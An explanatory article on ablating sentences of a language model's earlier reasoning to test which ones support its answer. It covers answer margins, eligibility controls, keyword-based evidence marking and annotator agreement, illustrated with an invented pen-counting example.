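# Ablating earlier reasoning to find which sentences support a language model's answer

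## What it means to ablate earlier reasoning

In machine learning, an ablation is an experiment in which a researcher removes one part of a system, such as a network layer or an input feature, and measures what changes. Large language models usually write out some reasoning before they answer, and that text remains in their input while they produce the answer. In a sentence ablation, the researcher removes or alters some sentences of that reasoning, has the model answer again and compares the results. If the answer changes much more than it does after a similar edit elsewhere in the reasoning, that is evidence that the edited sentences supported the original answer.

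Models differ widely in how much they depend on their earlier reasoning. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in sessions where the models call software tools over several turns and can read their reasoning from previous turns. They deleted all the reasoning from past turns but kept the actions and their results. The effect on task success ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points to a loss of 51.3, depending on the model. Because all the past reasoning was deleted at once, these results cannot show which sentences were responsible.

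### An invented example

The example below, including its token counts, is invented. Tokens are the pieces into which a model splits text, such as words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks. A question gives the number of boxes, the number of pens in each box and the number of broken pens, and asks how many good pens there are. The model wrote its reasoning when the question had 4 boxes. Someone then changed the question to 3 boxes, and the model has to answer it with the old reasoning still in its input.

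| | Sentence | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Let me read the question carefully. | 7 |
| S2 | There are 4 boxes. | 6 |
| S3 | Each box holds 12 pens. | 7 |
| S4 | Multiply first, then subtract. | 7 |
| S5 | So there are 4 × 12 = 48 pens. | 13 |
| S6 | 6 pens are broken. | 6 |
| S7 | That leaves 48 − 6 = 42. | 11 |
| S8 | The answer is 42. | 6 |

Researchers call a text like this a trace. The trace supports 42, the prior answer. The current answer, which is correct for 3 boxes, is 3 × 12 − 6 = 30. S3 and S6 are still true, but S2, S5, S7 and S8 are out of date.

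The mismatch is deliberate, because if the question still had 4 boxes, the model could get 42 either from the trace or by solving the problem again, and nobody could tell which. *Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) creates the same conflict with images. The model reasons about one image, then answers the same question about another image with a different correct answer.

### How a model reads its own reasoning

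A language model's context is the input it uses to produce the next token, including the instructions, the question, earlier conversation, and any reasoning it has already written. Reasoning that a model writes out step by step before answering is called a chain of thought. The model produces it one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it to the context, and the process repeats.

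Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of these probabilities, called the log-probability. It is 0 for a token with probability 1 and falls further below 0 as the token becomes less likely. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum.

Letting the model answer freely shows only which answer came out. To see how close another answer was, the researcher can score a fixed one by teacher forcing: put the tokens of that answer into the context one after another, whatever the model would have written itself, and record the probability it gave to each. For an answer *a* of *n* tokens in a context *C*, Fan and colleagues take the mean:

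ℓ(a | C) = (1/n) × [log p(a₁ | C) + log p(a₂ | C, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | C, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)]

Suppose the model splits 42 into the tokens "4" and "2" and gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. The score of 42, which is its mean log-probability, is then about −0.16. If the model gives "3" and "0" probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, the score of 30 is about −1.33. Deleting a sentence might bring the two scores much closer together while the model still writes 42, and a researcher who looked only at the written answer would miss the change.

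A sentence can influence the answer by more than one route. Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that pass every token through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information to each token's position from the positions before it, using weights that the network computes as it runs. S5 can therefore draw on S2, but not the reverse. To avoid repeating work, the model stores the vectors at each position that later positions will draw on, called cached states.

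When the model answers the pen question, it can attend to S2 directly. It can also attend to S5, whose cached states may contain information from S2 because the network computed them with S2 in context. Fan and colleagues had to address this indirect route when they tried to block models' access to their earlier reasoning. Blocking attention from the new answer to the trace was not enough, because the follow-up request also came after the trace and its cached states could carry information from the trace to the answer.

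Deleting S2 and running the model afresh on the shorter text closes both routes. It does not touch the figure 4 in the wording of S5. (Attention masking, which leaves the words in place but prevents later tokens from attending to them, has the same gap if it covers S2 alone.)

### Reading, writing and computing

People who ask which reasoning steps "matter" may be asking which sentences influence the answer when the model reads the finished trace, which sentences changed the course of the reasoning while the model was writing it, or where the model did the computation.

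S4, "Multiply first, then subtract", may well have determined everything the model wrote after it. But deleting S4 when the model reads the finished trace would probably change little, because S5 and S7 have already carried out the plan. To measure S4's influence on the writing, a researcher would have to use resampling, which means cutting the trace just before S4 and letting the model continue from there many times.

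In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found that two ways of measuring a sentence's importance gave different results on real traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Sentences that performed calculations shifted the answers most when they stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer. When they let the model keep writing instead, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt ranked as more important than calculations.

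*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) similarly distinguishes generation from "consumption time", when a model reads a completed chain. In probes during generation, the final answer was settled early in fewer than 5% of cases. Yet models that read a finished chain tended to follow whatever answer its text stated, most strongly in the range of 3 to 7 billion parameters. The intermediate steps matter while the model writes the chain, even though the reading experiment alone might suggest that they do nothing.

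It is even harder to tell from the text where in the trace the network did the computation. S5 displays the product 4 × 12 = 48, but the network may have computed 48 while processing S3, or may have already computed 42 before it wrote any of these sentences. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of such early computation from Boppana and colleagues, who could decode a model's final answer from its activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) before the answer appeared in the trace.

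Sentence ablation tests reading directly, since it changes the finished text and leaves the question and the model unchanged. It gives hints at best about writing and computing. Reading is still worth studying for its own sake, because in the tool-calling sessions of Li, Jia and colleagues, each later turn has to work with finished reasoning.

### From erasing words to cutting traces

The method is older than chain of thought. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied it to classifiers, which are networks that label text, for example by marking a film review as positive or negative. They erased a word, a dimension of the vectors that represent words, or a unit inside the network, and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative importance. For example, erasing "bonehead" from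 a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" improved the prediction.

They also found that one dimension of a popular set of word vectors dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the classifier, another dimension became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, performance did not drop, because the classifier could get the same information from the remaining dimensions. Reasoning traces have this redundancy too, so it is still a difficulty for ablation. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that after an edit to a single important step, models could still recover the correct answer from the other steps.

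*ERASER* (2019) assembled language datasets in which human annotators had marked the snippets that support each output, so researchers could erase what a person would call evidence instead of single words. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods were variants of one procedure. They differed in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure and how they summarise each feature's influence. Anyone who ablates a reasoning trace has to make the same three choices.

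Covert and colleagues traced the logic of ablation to John Stuart Mill's method of difference: if two cases differ in only one circumstance, and only one of them shows the effect, that circumstance belongs to the cause or the effect. It is hard to change only one circumstance in a text. Deleting S5, for example, removes a multiplication but also shortens the trace by 13 tokens.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, carried the approach over to written reasoning. They wanted to know whether such reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. Their main model had 175 billion parameters. They gave it eight multiple-choice tasks, sampled 100 pieces of reasoning for each question and intervened in four ways:

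- They cut the reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer from what was left.
- They had a language model rewrite one sentence with a mistake in it, then let the original model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole reasoning with rows of dots, to test whether extra tokens help by themselves.
- They had a language model reword the opening sentences without seeing the question, to test whether the exact phrasing carried hidden information.

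The results depended heavily on the task. On three sets of grade-school science questions, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. The dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording barely reduced it, so neither the extra tokens nor the particular phrasing seemed to explain why reasoning helps.

On the logic puzzles of LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet answers were more sensitive to truncation of the reasoning than on any of the other seven tasks except AQuA. A model can evidently rely on reasoning that barely improves its accuracy, so a test of the reasoning's influence should not use accuracy as its only measure.

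The four interventions mix tests of reading and writing. Truncation tests reading, because the model adds nothing to the trace before it answers. The inserted mistake tests both, because everything after the mistake is new text. Lanham and colleagues chose not to reword whole traces because the last sentences, like S8, almost always state the answer, and a model that reads it there would simply repeat it. They also acknowledged that their method was limited because they had no separate view of the model's internal reasoning to check the results against.

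Researchers still use both the dots and the truncation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the entire trace with a single "..." and counts the reasoning as faithful if the prediction changes. Scalena and colleagues truncated traces from three recent models sentence by sentence, on mathematics, logic and science questions. They kept only traces where the model failed without the reasoning and gained at least 0.5 in confidence with it. In 3,119 traces from one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, the sentence that raised confidence most raised it by a median of 4.6 times as much as the sentence that raised it second most. The sentences after it usually changed little, even where the model appeared to be rechecking its work.

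They preferred truncation because editing a trace is noisy. The outcome depends on how the model interprets the altered text, and the model may fill a gap with reasoning it never writes down. The objection is fair, but truncation has a limitation too. If the pen trace is cut after S7, the model will presumably answer 42, and the jump in confidence at S7 measures what S7 adds to S1 through S6. The jump does not show whether S7 would have been enough without S5, or whether S2 still contributes anything once S5 has repeated its figure. Testing this requires removing a sentence from the middle, keeping the rest, and using controls to deal with the noise.

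### Why sentences

Bogdan and colleagues argue for dividing a trace into sentences rather than tokens or paragraphs. They say a sentence is more coherent than a token and often coincides with one reasoning step, whereas a paragraph is more likely to combine several. Their traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so testing one sentence at a time takes about 1/29 as many runs as testing one token at a time.

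The pen trace shows the problem with deleting very small or very large units. If a researcher deletes the single token "4" from S5, the model reads "So there are × 12 = 48 pens", which is so malformed that the damage itself might cause any change in the answer. Deleting the paragraph removes all eight sentences at once, so the researcher learns about as much as from deleting the whole history.

*CALM* (2026), a method for shortening overlong reasoning, divides traces at natural paragraph or step boundaries rather than at every sentence, and samples a trial answer at each boundary. This is sensible for deciding when to stop reasoning, but poorly suited to distinguishing a premise from the deduction next to it.

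A single sentence can also contain several pieces of information. S5 restates the number of boxes and the pens per box and gives their product, all in 13 tokens. If deleting S5 changes the answer, the experiment shows that the sentence matters, but not which of those pieces the model was using.

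## Choosing cases and measuring the answer

If the pen question has 4 boxes, an answer of 42 after an edit would not show whether the model used the trace, since the model could have solved the problem again. An edit is informative only when the trace affects the answer, so researchers have to find such cases before editing.

### Can the model answer without the trace?

Garcia proposes a question-only control. The researcher gives the model the same questions with the reasoning and without it, and goes on to interpret edits only if

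accuracy with the trace − accuracy from the question alone > ε

Here ε is the smallest gap the researcher considers meaningful, and a paired statistical test must show that the observed gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

On 100 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5-3B got 97% right with the reasoning and 6% without it. On 60 synthetic problems, the same model got 18.3% right with the reasoning and 8.3% without it. A gap that small could easily be chance (p = 0.180), so Garcia treats this model's other results on those problems as descriptive. Phi-3-mini, a model of similar size, passed the control on the same 60 problems, getting 80.0% right with the reasoning and 23.3% without it, so a set of problems can suit one model but not another.

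The control also depends on how much the model may write before it answers. In another of Garcia's tests, Qwen 2.5-3B solved 147 of 300 GSM8K problems by writing out its reasoning. When it had to answer those 147 immediately, from the question alone, it got only 12% right. If the model can write new reasoning after an edit, it should be able to in the control too. Otherwise the control will understate what the model can do without the old trace.

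Even when there is an average gap, the model may solve some problems from the question alone. Garcia's 32-billion-parameter model solved 30 of 100 problems this way. When Garcia put a wrong answer at the end of otherwise correct reasoning, the model followed it in only one of 100 cases, perhaps because it already knew some of the answers. Garcia therefore checked the 70 problems that the model could not solve from the question alone. It followed the wrong answer in 1.4% of them, so knowing the answers did not explain the result.

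Passing the control shows that the model uses something in the trace, but not necessarily the reasoning. The GSM8K traces end with the correct answer, so the model could be copying it.

### One question, two images

The other way to find informative cases is to make the trace and the task support different answers, as in the pen question with 3 boxes. Fan and colleagues did this with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They used 800 pairs of images from *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), with 200 pairs from each of four benchmarks covering charts, geometry, competition mathematics and university-level questions.

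To make a pair, annotators took a benchmark image and picked out the detail the answer depended on. They described a change that would give the question a different answer, had an image generator make it, and asked for revisions until the result was good enough. The question had to make sense for both images, and both had to have the same resolution so that the model would receive the same number of image tokens. Shi and colleagues also had their models answer the question for each image separately, to check that the original and edited images were similarly difficult. Accuracy on the two sets differed by 0.1 to 6.3 percentage points.

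Fan and colleagues ran the test in four steps:

1. The model answers the question about the edited image, and the researchers keep its reasoning.
2. In a separate run without that reasoning, the model answers the same question about the original image.
3. If both answers are right, the pair is eligible for that model.
4. The model receives the original image, the question and its reasoning about the edited image, followed by a sentence that begins "Wait, let me check the figure again". It continues from there.

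The current answer is the answer to the original image, and the prior answer is the answer to the edited image. The model answered correctly for the edited image, so its reasoning coherently supports the prior answer. It also answered correctly for the original image, so if it fails to switch to the current answer, the reason is not simply that it can't understand the original image.

Fan and colleagues keep only problems that the model can solve without the trace, whereas Garcia wants problems that it cannot. The rules differ because they apply to traces that support different answers. If the trace supports the correct answer, a model that can solve the problem without it will give that answer whatever happens to the trace. If the trace supports a wrong answer, a model that cannot solve the problem might repeat that answer because it has no better one, so repeating it is evidence of reliance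 on the trace only if the model could have solved the problem without it.

The 16 models and 800 pairs gave 12,800 possible combinations, which Fan and colleagues call model-sample instances. About a third of these, 4,159, were eligible. The number per model ranged from 60 for the base version of Gemma-4-12B to 469 for the "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B, which writes long reasoning before it answers. The results therefore cover questions that are fairly easy for the model being tested, and not harder ones, where a model might well rely more on reasoning it has already written.

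Eligibility also depends on a single correct answer per image, and some of those answers may be lucky guesses, particularly on multiple-choice questions. The model would probably miss a few if it answered the original images again without any old reasoning. The trace is therefore not the only cause of a current-answer rate below 100% in the fourth step.

### What the trace does without the image

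A case is eligible if the old reasoning could affect the answer, even though the model might still ignore it. Fan and colleagues tested whether the old reasoning can produce the prior answer by itself. They kept the question and the reasoning but withheld the current image, presented the reasoning as a finished reply, and had the user ask the question again.

The 16 models gave the prior answer in between 53.3% of cases (the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B) and 99.2% (Qwen3.5-9B). The instruction-tuned Gemma-4-31B gave the prior answer in 92.7% of cases without the image and 4.4% with the image. A trace can therefore be enough to produce an answer when the model has no other evidence, even if it rarely determines the answer when the image is present. The test leaves the old answer statement in place, so it cannot distinguish reusing the reasoning from copying its last line.

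*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies a version of this control to text. It looks at cases where models read reasoning that contains an error and still give the right answer. One explanation is that they ignore the reasoning and solve the problem again. The paper tests this by removing the question, which leaves the faulty reasoning as the only context. Models still gave right answers, especially larger models, presumably because the reasoning contained enough of the problem for them to correct the error. A correct answer therefore does not prove that the model ignored the reasoning.

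Swapping an image mid-conversation is artificial, and the swap itself might cause the trouble. Fan and colleagues checked this using mistakes that models make on their own. They ran four versions of Qwen3-VL on the ordinary benchmark images, kept the questions each one got wrong, and asked it to look again, either with the faulty reasoning still in the context or with it removed.

| Model | Corrected, faulty reasoning kept | Corrected, faulty reasoning removed | Difference (points) |
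|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 34.7% | 52.9% | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 20.8% | 46.1% | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 42.3% | 61.4% | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 25.6% | 52.0% | 26.4 |

Without the old reasoning, the models corrected around half of their mistakes, so they could answer many of these questions. Keeping the reasoning lowered the correction rate by 18.2 to 26.4 points. This is good evidence that the effect of the trace as a whole does not depend on the image swap, at least in this one model family.

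### Counting the answers that models write

The most direct measure is to let the model write freely and count the answers. Let *rᵢ* be the response in case *i*, *yᵢ* the current answer and *yᵢ⁻* the prior answer. Let J(r, a) be 1 if response *r* gives answer *a*, and 0 otherwise. Over *N* eligible cases,

current-answer rate = (1/N) × [J(r₁, y₁) + … + J(r_N, y_N)]

prior-answer rate = (1/N) × [J(r₁, y₁⁻) + … + J(r_N, y_N⁻)]

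Fan and colleagues judge the two matches separately, which allows four outcomes. Here they are for some invented responses to the pen question with 3 boxes:

| Response | Matches 30? | Matches 42? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are 30 good pens." | yes | no | current only |
| "I checked, and it is still 42." | no | yes | prior only |
| "It was 42 with 4 boxes, but now it is 30." | yes | yes | both |
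| "There are 36 good pens." | no | no | neither |

When the 16 models continued from the intact trace, their current-answer rate averaged 14.32% and their prior-answer rate averaged 78.77%, while 8.35% of responses matched neither answer. The three figures add up to more than 100% because the 1.44% of responses that matched both answers count towards both rates.

The "both" outcome is rare enough to matter little, but the "neither" outcome is important to track. If an edit lowers the prior-answer rate by 20 points, the model may have recovered the current answer in all those cases, or it may have written something else. When Fan and colleagues removed the evidence-bearing sentences, the share of responses that matched neither answer rose to 26.50%. Reporting only the prior-answer rate would make such an edit look more helpful than it was.

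Measuring the answer also requires deciding whether a response matches a target. Because "0.5", "1/2" and "50%" may all be the same answer, Fan and colleagues used another language model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, as a judge. It received the name of the dataset, the two target answers and the response, but no image, and returned a yes or no for each target. In a separate evaluation, they compared the judge with a set of fixed rules, which takes less compute. The two disagreed about at least one target for 951 of 3,600 responses, or 26.42%. Fan and colleagues chose the judge, which is reasonable because rules often miss equivalent wordings, but the disagreement alone does not show which method was wrong.

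Researchers can test a judge on answers that leave no room for interpretation. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, does this with questions whose answers are whole numbers. Fixed rules could extract a final answer from 70,431 of 95,072 responses, and the judge, GPT-5, agreed with the rules on 99.31% of those. It was too lenient in 351 cases and too strict in 132. *KCSAT-ML* concludes that the judge had no systematic tendency either way, although the lenient errors outnumber the strict ones by more than two to one. The test also leaves out the quarter of responses in which the rules found no answer, which are presumably harder to judge.

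Smaller judges also tend to be lenient. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that in 60 to 65% of their errors, its three best judges accepted a wrong answer. Constant leniency does little damage to an ablation because it raises the rates similarly before and after the edit. It does more damage if the edit changes how the model writes. A model that has lost half its trace may ramble and mention several numbers, which gives a lenient judge more chances to find a match.

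### The answer margin

To catch shifts that leave the written answer unchanged, researchers can use the answer margin, which compares the scores of two fixed answers. With ℓ(a | C) as the mean token log-probability of answer *a* in context *C*, Fan and colleagues define it as

m(C) = ℓ(y | C) − ℓ(y⁻ | C)

A positive margin favours the current answer and a negative one favours the prior answer. In the pen question, suppose that an edit changes the scores as follows (the numbers are invented):

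| | Current answer, 30 | Prior answer, 42 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| After the edit | −0.7 | −1.5 | +0.8 |

The shift is 0.8 − (−0.8) = +1.6. Of this, 0.5 comes from the rise of the current answer and 1.1 from the fall of the prior answer. Fan and colleagues also give a formula that turns the two scores into shares:

share of the current answer = exp ℓ(y | C) / [exp ℓ(y | C) + exp ℓ(y⁻ | C)]

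In the example, this share rises from 31% to 69%. It measures the model's preference between two candidate answers, not the probability that the model will write 30, because it leaves out 36 and all other answers.

The margin doesn't show how the individual scores changed. If the edit had lowered the current answer's score to −2.0 and the prior answer's to −2.8, the margin would again be +0.8 and the shift +1.6. But both answers would be less likely than before, and the model would probably be moving toward a third answer. It is safer to report both scores alongside the margin.

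**Answers of different lengths.** We take a mean because every extra token lowers a sum of log-probabilities, so raw sums can favour short answers, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) points out. But the mean can favour long answers that contain easily predicted tokens. Suppose one candidate is a single token with probability 0.3, and another is three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95. The model is more than three times as likely to write the short one (0.30 against 0.09), but the short one's mean log-probability is lower (−1.20 against −0.80) because the two easy tokens raise the long one's average.

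*Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) rejects the mean because it replaces a bias towards short options with one towards predictable options. Instead, it scores each option by how much the prompt raises its log-probability over a neutral prompt. Ablation has a similar safeguard. The two candidates stay the same before and after the edit, so any fixed advantage one has cancels out of the shift in the margin. That advantage does not cancel out of the margin itself, so "the margin moved by 1.6" is a safer claim than "the margin crossed zero".

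Fan and colleagues also score both answers in the same form, so they never compare a letter with a long string. If both answers have a valid option letter, they score the letters. Otherwise, they score the values.

A high score does not guarantee that the model will write the answer. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) adds up the probabilities of different ways to split the same answer into tokens, such as with and without a leading space. An answer with two such variants at 0.25 each scores 0.50 and beats an answer with a single variant at 0.40, but a model that always writes its most likely next token would write the answer at 0.40. The paper also addresses a problem with scoring numbers. The score of "1" includes cases where the model goes on to write "12", unless the researcher also multiplies by the probability that no further digit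 follows.

Models can score much higher when their answer is chosen by comparing the likelihoods of the options than when they have to write it. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), small English-language models reached 71.6% on a set of science questions when the option with the highest raw log-likelihood counted as the answer, 65.7% when the scores were normalised by token count, and 33.1% when the models had to write the answer. Part of that last drop may come from the marking, which required an exact match, but the three figures clearly do not measure the same ability.

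In an ablation, the margin can therefore change a lot while the written answer stays the same. If an edit takes the pen margin from −3.0 to −0.6, the shift of +2.4 is larger than in the example above, but 42 is still ahead of 30. Fan and colleagues found something like this in cases where the model had already switched to the current answer. They asked the same question again and compared the result with a conversation that had never contained the old reasoning. The old reasoning moved the margin towards the prior answer by 0.547 on average, but the current-answer rate fell by only 2.14 points and the prior-answer rate rose by 0.98.

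The reverse can also happen, because the researcher scores the candidates at a fixed point, whereas a model that writes freely may add several sentences before it answers, and those sentences can lead it to a different answer. The written answers are better evidence for claims about what the model will do, while the margin is better for detecting weak support.

### Comparing each case with itself

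For each case *i*, Fan and colleagues subtract the margin in one condition from the margin in the other, with the model, the question, the image and the settings held fixed:

Δmᵢ = m(edited contextᵢ) − m(intact contextᵢ)

They report these paired differences as their main result, along with the paired differences in the rates of written answers. Levels are hard to compare across models because models differ in how confident their probabilities are, how they phrase answers and which cases are eligible. For example, if an edit moves one model's margin from −5.0 to −3.0 and another's from −0.5 to +1.5, it has the same effect of +2.0 on both, even though the margins themselves are very different.

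How often a model gives the prior or current answer also depends on how the researcher presents the old reasoning. When the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B continued directly from its old reasoning, it gave the prior answer in 56.2% of cases. When the old reasoning appeared as a finished reply and the user asked again, the model gave the prior answer in 7.0% of cases. These two figures come from somewhat different sets of cases. The current-answer rate rose only from 15.8% to 22.6%, so most responses in the second arrangement matched neither answer.

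Shi and colleagues saw a far better recovery when the user explicitly asked the model to look at the image again. Accuracy rose from 34.1% to 85.4% for the thinking version of their largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B. But for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, Fan and colleagues report a slightly lower current-answer rate after a new user turn, 44.9% against 49.5%. The effect of a new turn evidently varies, so it would be a mistake to compare an edited trace in one arrangement with an intact trace in the other.

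Pairing does not determine how to average over models. Fan and colleagues often give each model equal weight, so the 60 cases from the base version of Gemma-4-12B count for as much as the 469 from Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking. This keeps models with many eligible cases from dominating the average, but the small groups add more noise. The 4,159 instances are also not fully independent, because they come from at most 800 questions, and a question with an unusually persuasive trace may affect several models in the same way.

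## Marking the sentences that may carry evidence

After choosing the cases, the researcher has to decide which sentences in each trace count as evidence. Fan and colleagues wanted to remove the observations, quantities, relations and deductions that supported the prior answer. They had thousands of traces, so they used a program that marks sentences by their wording. A marked sentence is only a candidate, because its wording suggests that it holds evidence but only the ablation can show whether it affects the answer.

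### Marking by keywords

The program works in three steps:

1. It removes the answer statement, which it finds by looking for expressions such as "final answer" and "the answer is", or the formatting command that draws a box around a result. If it finds none of these and the trace has more than two sentences, it removes the last sentence.
2. It splits the rest at line breaks and at the full stops, question marks and exclamation marks that end sentences.
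3. It marks a sentence as evidence-bearing if the sentence meets at least one of the four rules below.

| Rule | What the sentence contains |
|---|---|
| Numbers and symbols | a number, a fraction or square root in mathematical notation, or one of =, <, >, ± and the degree sign |
| Options | an explicit reference to an option or answer by a letter from A to J |
| Visual words | one of 33 terms, such as "diagram", "axis", "triangle", "red", "left" or "shown" |
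| Mathematical and reasoning words | one of 25 terms, such as "sum", "radius", "calculate", "so", "because" or "answer" |

In the pen trace, S8 contains "the answer is", so the program removes it before marking anything. Otherwise S8 would count as evidence twice over, because of the number 42 and the word "answer". The other seven sentences come out as follows:

| Sentence | Tokens | Cues | Marked? |
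|---|---|---|---|
| S1: Let me read the question carefully. | 7 | none | no |
| S2: There are 4 boxes. | 6 | number | yes |
| S3: Each box holds 12 pens. | 7 | number | yes |
| S4: Multiply first, then subtract. | 7 | none | no |
| S5: So there are 4 × 12 = 48 pens. | 13 | numbers, "=", "so" | yes |
| S6: 6 pens are broken. | 6 | number | yes |
| S7: That leaves 48 − 6 = 42. | 11 | numbers, "=" | yes |

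The marked sentences have 43 tokens and the unmarked ones have 14. The marked group includes S3 and S6, which are still true, because keywords cannot separate outdated evidence from current evidence. Deleting the group removes both kinds, but the model can still find the current facts in the question or, in Fan and colleagues' experiments, in the image.

### Why the rules come before the results

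Fan and colleagues describe their rules as outcome-independent. The program applies the same word lists to every trace, whatever the model answers after the edit.

Suppose a researcher instead deleted each sentence in turn, measured how far the answer margin moved, and called the sentences with the largest shifts evidence. The researcher would then always find that "evidence" moves the margin, even if no sentence had any effect. If each of eight deletions produced only normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the largest shift would still average about +0.43. Researchers can select sentences this way, but they then need fresh data to test the selection.

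Small adjustments can cause the same problem. A researcher who sees that deleting sentences with "calculate" changes little might drop the word from the list, and each such change would look reasonable by itself. It is safest to settle the word lists using traces that will not be part of the results.

### What the keywords get wrong

Many of the words on the lists have everyday uses, so the rules can mark sentences that state no facts. "So let me start again" is marked because of "so", though it contains no fact about the pens. "Is that right?" is marked because "right" is on the visual list, and "at this point" because of "point". The rules would have marked S4 if the model had worded the same plan as "Calculate the total first, then subtract". They can also miss facts, such as "Every box is full", which contains none of the cues but could matter a great deal to the number of pens.

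A trace may also state the answer well before the end. If the pen trace had "So we have 42 good pens" just before S8, the program would remove S8 and mark the other sentence as evidence. When no pattern matches, the program drops the last sentence, which can also be a mistake. In a trace that ends "That makes 42 good pens. I am fairly confident.", it drops the harmless last sentence and keeps the answer. If the pen trace ended at S7, the program would drop S7, which is a deduction. Fan and colleagues define the evidence and the answer statement so that they do not overlap, but the figure 42 can still appear in both.

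The rules also only mark a sentence or leave it unmarked, whereas *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* treats a step's importance as a matter of degree. For experiments that delete only part of the evidence, Fan and colleagues rank the marked sentences by their number of cues, counting option references twice. In the pen trace, S5 would rank first with five cues. S2, where the outdated figure first appears, would tie with S3 and S6 for the lowest score.

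Fan and colleagues say they designed the rules for high recall, which means catching most of the sentences that hold evidence, even if the rules also mark some that don't. This priority is sensible because a sentence without evidence does little harm in the marked group when the whole group is removed, but a missed piece of evidence ends up among the unmarked sentences, which serve as the control, and makes the two edits look more alike. However, almost every sentence in a mathematical trace may qualify. In the pen trace, the marked sentences make up three quarters of the tokens that remain after S8 is removed.

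They also do not claim that the marked sentences are the unique causal spans a human annotator would pick. For example, S5 might account for the whole effect of deleting the group, while S3 contributes nothing.

### Labelling what each sentence does

A language model can label sentences by their function instead of their vocabulary. Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the sentences of their traces into eight categories:

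| Category | What the sentence does | In the pen trace |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | reads or rephrases the problem | S1 |
| Plan generation | states or chooses a plan | S4 |
| Fact retrieval | recalls facts, formulas or details of the problem without computing | S2, S3, S6 |
| Active computation | does algebra, arithmetic or similar work | S5, S7 |
| Uncertainty management | expresses doubt, re-evaluates or backtracks | – |
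| Result consolidation | collects or summarises intermediate results | – |
| Self checking | verifies earlier steps | – |
| Final answer emission | states the final answer | S8 |

A researcher could count fact retrieval and active computation sentences as evidence. In the pen trace, this selects the same five sentences as the keywords do. In Bogdan and colleagues' traces, the two categories made up 52.8% of all sentences.

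The two methods differ more on the example sentences, which work out the area of a circle. The keyword rules would mark the examples for six of the eight categories, including "I'll solve this by applying the area formula", which is a plan but contains the word "area". Of the other two, one expresses doubt and contains no cue, and the other is the answer statement, which the program removes first. Function labels are better at keeping plans out of the evidence, but the researcher still has to decide which categories count as evidence, and should decide before seeing any results.

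To label the dependencies, Bogdan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the problem and the complete trace, and asked it to list the earlier sentences on which each sentence depends. The prompt also told it to make sure that a path led from earlier sentences to the final answer. GPT-4o might therefore list a chain of dependencies leading to the answer even when the answer didn't follow from the earlier sentences.

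### How well people agree

People can mark sentences by their meaning rather than by matching them against a word list, but two people may read the same sentence differently. Researchers measure their agreement with statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.885 for agreement on labels that describe each step's function. Two annotators independently labeled each of 31 traces, mostly on mathematics, physics and chemistry questions. The annotators were co-authors and were given the same division into steps, so people new to the scheme who had to divide the text themselves would probably agree less. The annotators disagreed most often about whether a step was reasoning or something else, such as planning. The scheme splits a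 sentence when its clauses serve different functions, as in "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check". Keyword marking would treat that whole sentence as evidence.

One of their labels, restatement, covers steps that copy or paraphrase the question or an earlier step and add nothing new. When the model wrote the pen trace, S2 was a restatement because the question gave 4 boxes. Once the question is changed to give 3, S2 no longer copies anything in the context. An annotator who discarded restatements as empty would discard the sentence that introduced the old figure into the trace. Annotators therefore have to consider what else will be in the model's context when it answers.

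Agreement is lower in some other studies. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.71 for two people who had already developed their categories together on other traces. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), annotators labelled reasoning traces from two versions of one model. Even after they relabelled them, kappa was only 0.48 for the version trained to reason at length and 0.19 for the other.

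A high agreement score can also reflect the labelling procedure. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a language model labelled the sentences of 164 traces and a person then checked every label. The kappa between the model's labels and the corrected ones was 0.91, which the study calls "workflow concordance". Because the person started from the model's labels, the score shows how few of them the person changed. Two people labelling separately might have agreed much less.

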